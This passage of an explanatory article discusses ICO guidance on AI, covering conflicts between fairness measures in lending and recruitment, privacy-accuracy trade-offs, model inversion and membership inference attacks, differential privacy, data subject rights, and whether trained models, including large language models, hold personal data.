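Under equal calibration, if the model gives some men and some women a 90% chance of repaying, the same proportion of each group should actually repay. That proportion need not be 90%, because the scores only have to be equally accurate for both groups.

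### How the measures conflict

These definitions can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its model scores every applicant at either 80% or 20%, and the scores are correct on average in both groups. The bank lends to everyone who scores 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 80% and get a loan | 50 | 20 |
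| Of these, how many repay | 40 | 16 |
| Applicants who score 20% and get no loan | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, how many would have repaid | 10 | 16 |
| People who would not repay but get a loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| People who would repay but get no loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The scores are equally calibrated, and statistical accuracy is 80% in both groups. However, the bank turns away half of the good borrowers in group B but only a fifth of those in group A. It also lends to a smaller share of the bad risks in group B.

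Better calibration cannot remove the difference, because the scores are already calibrated. In both groups, the bank makes one bad loan for every four good ones. If it also approved 80% of the good borrowers in group B, or about 26 of the 32, it would reject good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. But at the same ratio of bad loans to good, it would make six or seven bad loans in group B, which is about 9% of the 68 people who would not repay, compared with 20% in group A.

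Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the general result, often called the impossibility theorem of fairness, in 2016. In essence, a model cannot be calibrated for both groups and make each kind of error at the same rate in both, unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

Binns and Gallo stated the condition loosely, writing that equal calibration rules out equal false positives unless each class contains "an exactly equal number of people from different protected groups". The numbers need not match, because the same kind of model could give both groups the same error rates if group B had 200 applicants and half of each group would repay. The ICO's draft came closer, giving the exception as an equal "distribution of outcomes" between groups, although it too left out perfect prediction.

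A real bank could not complete this table from its own records, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate the 50% figure for group B, the most worrying number in the table.

### The trade-offs post

A month later, in a post that Inside Privacy dates to 25 July 2019, Binns and Gallo widened the discussion to conflicts among privacy, accuracy, fairness, explainability and security.

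Using data about more people, or more details about each person, usually makes a model more accurate but reduces privacy. Making a model fairer can make it less accurate. For example, a lender that stops using postcodes because they are a proxy for race may also lose legitimate information about job security. More data on a minority sometimes improves both fairness and accuracy, but it reduces privacy. Testing for discrimination also reduces privacy, since a lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

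Explanations can create a security risk by revealing trade secrets or information about people in the training data. Binns and Gallo thought the risk to trade secrets was quite low.

The ICO was more sceptical about the supposed choice between explainability and accuracy, which it said "may often be a false dichotomy". People can follow a small decision tree, and there are ways to explain more complicated systems, so an organisation that wants accuracy does not always have to give up explanations. The ICO added in the draft that simpler models perform well in many applications, so choosing one may reduce accuracy only slightly. The conflict can be real for deep learning, for instance in image recognition. The ICO advised organisations to use such "black box" models only after considering the risks, and with extra tools to interpret them.

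### A graph of possible systems

In the draft, the ICO suggested plotting the options on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. Each point is a system the organisation could build, with a particular type of model and amount of data. The best available systems form a curve that economists call a production-possibility frontier. On this curve, an organisation can improve privacy only by giving up accuracy, and vice versa.

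The shape of the curve shows how much improving one measure worsens the other. In one of the ICO's examples, no system did well on both. In another, systems in the middle of the curve did reasonably well on both, while those at the ends did slightly better on one but much worse on the other. An organisation that chose a system at either end would have to justify the choice.

The graph could also include limits on what is acceptable. Suppose a lender will not accept accuracy below 80% or use more than 20 facts about each applicant. It has three candidate models: one uses 90 facts and is 86% accurate, one uses 30 and is 84% accurate, and one uses 5 and is 70% accurate. None meets both limits. In such a case, the ICO advised against deploying any of them and suggested looking for other methods or data, reformulating the problem, or giving up on using AI for it.

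The graph's weakness is its privacy axis. The ICO admitted that privacy measures would be less exact than accuracy measures, and suggested several, including the amount of data, its sensitivity and the number of people affected. These measures can rank the same systems differently, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure. For example, a model that uses five facts about someone's health uses less data than one that uses 30 facts about their bank account, but it may be more intrusive.

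The draft also discussed constrained optimisation, a family of mathematical techniques that find the best value of one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The bank in the table decides 160 of its 200 cases correctly. It could use these techniques to find the most accurate decisions possible with the same scores if it had to lend to equal numbers in each group, which is one version of outcome parity. It would then decide at most 142 cases correctly, 18 fewer than before.

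But the bank gets 142 whether it lends to 20 people in each group or to 50. If it lends to 20, it refuses another 30 people in group A, 24 of whom would have repaid. If it lends to 50, it makes another 30 loans in group B, and 24 of those borrowers default. The two policies score the same, although they harm different people in different ways. The ICO likewise warned that privacy and fairness are hard to quantify, and that organisations should always add a broader, qualitative assessment.

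### From "trade-offs" to "competing interests"

In July 2020 the ICO replaced the term "trade-offs" with "competing interests" because, it said, the old term "could imply that you can trade away one legal obligation for another". Respondents had also doubted that the mathematical solutions were practical, so the ICO removed the worked example and kept only a short discussion of the mathematics.

The change made little difference to what organisations have to do. The ICO had already said in the draft that data protection compliance cannot be "traded away". *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, part of the ICO's current guidance, lists nearly the same steps for managing these choices as the draft did. Organisations should identify the conflicts, look for technical ways to reduce them, make someone accountable for the decision, document it and review it regularly.

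One important revision concerns when organisations must be ready to halt a system. Under the draft, they had to be ready to do so if they could not achieve "an appropriate trade-off" between data protection requirements. They must now be ready to do so if they cannot find a balance that "ensures compliance" with those requirements. The new wording is clearer and can no longer be read as permission to meet one requirement at the expense of another.

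The ICO still uses the older term "trade-offs". Its current section on competing interests includes a question about how to "manage these trade-offs". In 2023 it listed "inherent trade-offs" among the new material on fairness. In the audit toolkit, part of its *Data protection by design*, it tells organisations to document and review trade-offs.

This is probably because the choices are part of working out what the law requires. A lender is allowed to hold only the data it needs, but what it needs depends on how accurate its model has to be. If it decides that 84% accuracy is enough, data that would raise the figure to 86% become harder to justify. The lender still has to choose between accuracy and privacy, even though it is not exchanging one duty for another. The minimum limits on the graph showed this quite well, but unfortunately the ICO dropped them with the rest of the example.

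The philosopher Sina Fazelpour questions whether these conflicts are real, arguing that a formal trade-off between two properties of a model is not necessarily a conflict between the values behind them. Suppose a recruiter's model predicts whom past managers would have hired, and those managers were prejudiced against women. Correcting the prejudice lowers the model's measured accuracy, because its predictions match the managers' decisions less often, but the recruiter may end up with better staff and a fairer process.

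The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, however, defend making trade-offs deliberately. Their case is strongest when the measurements are sound. Whether someone repaid a loan, for example, is a fact and not a manager's opinion. The bank could try to predict better, or offer terms that more people in group B could afford, but until one of these works it has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept. It makes sense to ask Fazelpour's question first, since some conflicts will turn out to come from bad measurement, and then to choose openly among the remaining options.

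### Two kinds of legal fairness

None of these measures is enough to establish whether a system is lawful under the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that an organisation could satisfy the fairness principle in data protection and still breach the Act. They also noted that a disparity between groups is not always discrimination, that discrimination is not always unlawful, and that some algorithmic fairness techniques would not reduce the risk of breaking equality law. The ICO agreed and said its guidance covered only data protection.

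Data protection law and the Equality Act do not cover the same characteristics. Binns and Gallo's June 2019 list included language and property, which the Equality Act does not protect. Sex and age are protected characteristics under the Act but not special category data, while religion is both. An employer that wants to test a CV-scoring system for religious bias must therefore meet an additional legal condition to collect data on religion. The ICO suggests the one that covers monitoring equality of opportunity.

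The ICO's current guidance, *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, says the bank's lower scores for women may be lawful under the Equality Act if using the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. But some fairness techniques may conflict with equality law. Accepting a lower score from women than from men to equalise errors seems to be one of them, because it treats individual applicants differently by sex.

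The ICO no longer names the three families. It notes that some measures cannot be satisfied together, and treats them as one part of a wider assessment that includes power imbalances and the causes of unfairness. This is legally safer, but the 2019 post gave more help to a data scientist choosing a measure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

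### The recruitment audits

The ICO tested these ideas on real products between August 2023 and May 2024, in voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The tools searched for potential candidates, scored applications, or assessed people through games, tests and interviews. The audits excluded generative AI and biometric systems such as emotion detection in video interviews.

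The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part. These figures show that the companies were willing to cooperate, but not how well the changes worked. The ICO did, however, check progress at some companies with serious outstanding problems.

Most providers tested accuracy, using measures such as precision and recall, and repeated the tests after launch. One had run no planned test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave only indicative grades to trained managers, who could correct them, but said this standard would usually be too low for a system that made recruitment decisions on its own.

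Many providers tested for bias with the four-fifths rule, a form of outcome parity that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Although its scores are calibrated, the bank in the table would fail this test badly, because it lends to 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Providers that did not test outcomes usually relied on anti-classification, removing demographic information and proxies from the input.

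The most serious problem was that several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. They sometimes did this without candidates' knowledge or without a lawful basis. The guesses worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and providers generally could not show that the guesses were reliable enough to detect bias.

Unreliable group labels can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size. The second rate is 70% of the first, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If the provider mislabels a random fifth of each group as belonging to the other, the measured rates become 47% and 38%, and the tool passes because the ratio rises to 81%.

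One company had tested its search tool for bias only through an outside firm that used artificial data. The company guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their profiles and let recruiters filter people in or out on that basis, which the ICO thought unlikely to be fair. The ICO recommended asking candidates instead, for example in an optional survey after the recruitment process. Some people will decline to answer, and those who do answer may not be typical, but the labels will come from the candidates.

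The auditors also examined how providers handled "privacy trade-offs". The ICO had called this term misleading four years earlier. Several providers had not recorded any assessment of these trade-offs, and others could not show that they had considered them.

When the ICO (2024) published the results, it also issued questions for employers to ask suppliers before buying a tool. Its March 2026 draft guidance, *What else do we need to consider*, suggests manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions for bias, then adjusting thresholds or retraining the model if necessary. It also says that monitoring a system's statistical accuracy does not count as human intervention.

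The ICO now expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs and suggests monthly bias reviews as good practice, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. Monthly figures could be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but a small employer would learn very little from them. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool shortlists three of each, the selection rates are equal. If it shortlists one woman fewer, the rate for women is only two-thirds of the rate for men, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

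## Personal data inside a trained model

An organisation that has finished training and testing a model may want to delete the data and share or sell the model. Whether data protection law still applies depends on what the new owner could learn from the model about the people in the data. In September 2019 Binns and Paterson warned that a model's predictions can sometimes reveal information about these people, contrary to the usual assumption.

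Some models store training examples by design. A k-nearest neighbours model scores a loan applicant by finding the past borrowers most similar to her, so it has to keep their records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, keeps the examples that fix the boundary's position. Anyone who buys such a model receives those people's data, and Binns and Paterson told sellers to treat the sale as a transfer of personal data.

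Other models contain only numbers calculated from the data, but they leak by accident because an outsider can use the numbers or the predictions to work out facts about an individual. With some models, nobody can recover anything about one person. For example, if a lender fits a formula with two coefficients to the records of 100,000 borrowers, no single borrower has much effect on either coefficient. But the owner of a complex model often can't tell whether it leaks.

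### What the attacks recovered

In a model inversion attack, someone who already knows a few things about a person in the training data uses the model to infer more. Binns and Paterson's medical example comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014). The model predicted the right dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, from patients' genetic markers, age, height and other details. To infer a patient's genetic marker, the researchers tried each possible marker and chose the one that best fitted the patient's actual dose, allowing for how common each marker was. They identified the marker correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model.

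The post mentioned only that the attacker had demographic information, but in the study the attacker also knew the patient's stable dose. The post also said that such attacks go beyond generic inferences about similar people, but this one barely did, since it was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the gain came from a biological link between genes and dose, which would expose patients who had never taken part. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016) argues that developers cannot prevent inferences of this kind, because a useful model has to capture patterns that hold across the population.

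The post's other example was a facial recognition system. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained models on photographs of 40 people. Starting from a blank image, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image showed a particular person. Online workers then tried to pick that person out of five photographs, or to say that the person was not among them.

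Binns and Paterson reported that reviewers matched the faces with 95% accuracy. That was the study's best result, and it applied only to the simplest of three models and to "skilled" reviewers, who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% right. Across all reviewers, accuracy was 75% on that model and lower on the other two. Guessing would have given under 20%, so the attack clearly worked. But the ICO's current guidance, in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, still gives the 95% figure without these qualifications.

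The post called both examples black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. But the main face results relied on white-box access, in which the attacker has the model itself. A black-box version took about a minute on the simplest model but would have needed 50 to 80 days on the others.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that reveals only whether someone's record was in the training data. This can still be serious if everyone in the data has dementia or HIV. The post's hypothetical example was a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that used records from Texas to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone.

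The researchers first trained "shadow" models on similar data, so they knew which records each had used. They then trained another model to recognise how the shadow models' confidence scores differed between those records and new ones. When they applied it to the hospital model, it was right over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That test used equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. Suppose the attack classifies 70% of each group correctly and is run on all 67,330 Texas records, of which the model used 10,000. It would flag 7,000 people who were in the training data and about 17,200 who were not, so fewer than three in ten flags would be right. However, the risk varied by procedure, and for more than 20 of them, over 85% of the records flagged in the original test were members.

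### Why models leak, and the safeguards

The hospital model was right about 66% of the patients in its training data but only 51% of other patients. This gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples as well as general patterns. An overfitted model tends to give higher confidence scores to records it was trained on, and membership inference exploits this difference. Overfitting is more likely with too many features or too few examples. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small groups of hospital patients are especially exposed and the shadow-model test can substantially underestimate leakage.

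Avoiding overfitting reduces the risk but does not remove it. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) found that even a model that does not overfit can reveal who was in its training data.

Binns and Paterson suggested withholding confidence scores where attackers could exploit them. But under the advice in other posts in the series, human reviewers would see those scores. Rounding the scores may be a reasonable compromise, because a loan officer can still tell which cases are doubtful. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, their attack no longer produced a recognisable face, although they had not tried adapting it to the rounding.

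A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can also watch queries for suspicious activity, limit their number and block users. It loses this control once it hands over the whole model. The post nevertheless made developers responsible for ensuring that their clients' use of a model did not expose the training data. After respondents to the 2020 consultation called this unreasonable, the ICO changed the duty to "assessing and mitigating" the risk. The change seems right, since a developer cannot guarantee what its clients will do.

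For most organisations, ordinary security failures are probably a bigger danger than either attack. In their May post, Binns and colleagues described employers sending past hiring data to a recruitment firm. Staff copy the data into a separate database, export and compress it, upload it to the cloud and save it again after cleaning. Any forgotten copy could leak. The firm may also depend on insecure third-party code. The post recommended logging every movement of the data, deleting intermediate files and keeping the development environment separate from other systems.

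### Using less personal data

An organisation can also reduce the damage from a leak by using less personal data. In August, Binns and Gallo explained how developers could do this and so meet the legal duty of data minimisation. The simplest method is feature selection, in which developers drop the facts that do not help the prediction. They cannot justify collecting everything by showing afterwards that some of it was useful.

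Developers can also add noise. For example, a predictive keyboard could mix false words into the data it sends to the company. The company could still find common patterns across many users without knowing which words any one of them had typed.

In federated learning, several hospitals might each train a model on their own patients' data and share only the resulting adjustments, called gradients, which a central system combines. Gradients can still reveal personal information. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), also notes that keeping the data where they are does not fully protect privacy.

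Local processing protects the person the model makes a prediction about. For example, a phone can choose an advert itself, without sending data about the user's habits to an advertiser. The company that designs and distributes the model may be a controller even if the data never leave the phone.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy measures how much a result depends on any one person's data. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training program that adds noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

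Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε (epsilon) is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without the person's data, so an observer can learn little about whether that person's data was included. If ε were zero, the results would not depend on the data and would be useless.

Suppose a lender asks borrowers whether they have ever lied on a loan application. Each borrower privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails.

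If 40% of borrowers say yes, the lender can estimate how many have lied. About 25% of all borrowers say yes because of the second toss. The other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of borrowers have lied. But no single answer is reliable, because only about 56% of those who say yes have lied.

A borrower who has lied says yes 75% of the time, and one who hasn't says yes 25% of the time. The ratio is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of three, or about 1.1.

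The guarantee covers one answer. If the lender repeats the question with fresh coin tosses, the limit on the ratio triples each time, reaching about 59,000 after ten rounds. The noise also widens the margin of error. With 1,000 borrowers, it is about six percentage points, compared with three if everyone had told the truth.

The guarantee also does not prevent conclusions about groups. If the survey suggested that self-employed people lie more often, the lender might distrust all of them, including those who refused to answer. The guarantee does not establish whether the lender had a lawful reason to ask.

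The harm from differential privacy can be much worse than a wider margin of error. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that an ε of 1 or less stopped their attack, but in simulated clinical trials, models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times that of standard fixed dosing. Respondents to the consultation said that differential privacy was not mature enough for real use, and the ICO added a warning saying so.

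### Whether a model can be personal data

The legal argument behind the September post comes from *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018), written before Binns joined the ICO. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data, which identifies people only when combined with additional information, as personal data. *Algorithms that remember* argued that a model open to inversion is similar, because it can reveal personal data when combined with other information the attacker has.

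One organisation may hold the model while another holds the information needed to identify people from it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* that data can be personal even if no single organisation has everything needed to identify someone. The test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the available means of identification, given their cost, the time needed and the state of technology. The fact that someone's data was in the training set could also be personal data, because the court held in *Nowak* that the term can cover any kind of information about a person, however mundane.

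If a model is personal data, its developer needs a lawful basis for passing it on, and a successful attack could amount to a data breach. Veale and colleagues still doubted that treating models as personal data was a good basis for regulating AI. A model can profile people harmfully without leaking anything, and it seemed arbitrary to them to give people rights only if the model had a security flaw.

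### Requests for access, correction and erasure

In October 2019, Binns's *Enabling access, erasure, and rectification rights in AI systems* applied individuals' rights separately to training data, outputs and models. Removing names from training data does not exempt the data from these rights. For example, a retailer's data might contain a pattern of purchases unique to one customer, who could help the retailer find it by listing what she had bought recently. The retailer does not have to collect extra data just to make such searches possible.

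Correcting an output is usually more urgent than correcting a training record, because a wrong prediction in a customer's profile may affect how the retailer treats her, while one wrong address among hundreds of thousands barely affects a model. The retailer must erase training data on a valid request if it no longer needs them, but it may have grounds to keep them for retraining or testing.

Erasing a person's training data does not normally mean deleting the model, unless the model contains that data. The owner of a support vector machine may be able to look up a training example stored in the model and give the person a copy, but has to retrain or delete the model to correct or erase that example.

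Binns thought that where a model might leak personal data by accident, an organisation might be unable to tell whether a person's request had any basis unless that person produced evidence that the model revealed their data. Few people could do that, and Veale and colleagues had already warned that even regulators would struggle to prove that a model leaked. But Binns also asked organisations to test for leaks regularly, which places the burden more fairly.

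Respondents to the consultation disputed the draft's claim that retraining should not be prohibitively expensive. The ICO conceded that the cost could be prohibitive in some cases, even for models that contain personal data by design. It thought good model management would reduce the cost, but accepted that the law might not require it. It did not say how the right to erasure applies when retraining costs too much.

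Others said they could not fulfil requests because their suppliers did not give them the necessary information or functions. The ICO replied that a controller must choose a service that lets it meet its obligations.

### Large language models

The posts did not cover large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text to predict the next word. Most of these models belong with those that leak by accident, because their designers do not set out to store particular documents. Their output is text, so a leak can be a readable passage from the training data.

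*Five things privacy experts know about AI*, by the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, explains that models memorise some of their training data, keeping high-fidelity copies of it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

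Membership inference has been less successful against these models. Jamie Hayes and colleagues showed in 2025 that strong attacks can work on language models, but only to a limited extent in realistic conditions. This offers little reassurance to any one person, because a model that reveals little about most of its training data may still reproduce someone's phone number. The risk may also be higher when a company trains a model further on its own records. AI News' *CAMIA privacy attack reveals what AI models memorise* gives clinical notes and internal emails as examples.

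Regulators have disagreed about the legal consequences. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024, which does not bind the UK, that regulators should judge each model individually. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. A model designed to provide information about those people cannot be anonymous.

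This is close to the argument of Veale and colleagues, but it puts more of the burden on developers, who have to document why their model is anonymous. Extracting one person's details from the model would be strong evidence against that claim, while a failed attack would be much weaker evidence for it, since a better attack might succeed.

The ICO also published its position in December 2024, in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, which drew on replies from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. It rejected the argument that a model raises no data protection issues because it does not "store" personal data. It said that generative models may embed training data in a form that people can retrieve, but that it needed more research on when this happens. A UK developer would therefore be unwise to treat a language model trained on personal data as anonymous without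 testing it. Even if the model is anonymous, its output about a named person can be personal data.

The right to erasure is the hardest to apply. Retraining a large model for one person would be extremely expensive, and a filter that blocks the person's name from the output leaves any memorised data in the model. In its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, Privacy International concluded that the major generative models cannot uphold people's rights under the UK GDPR, and that innovation does not justify permitting them. The ICO had little evidence on what compliance would cost. Its call for evidence on individual rights drew 11 responses on impact, according to its *Further exploration of impact feedback*. Seven respondents agreed that costs were likely, but only one gave any detail.
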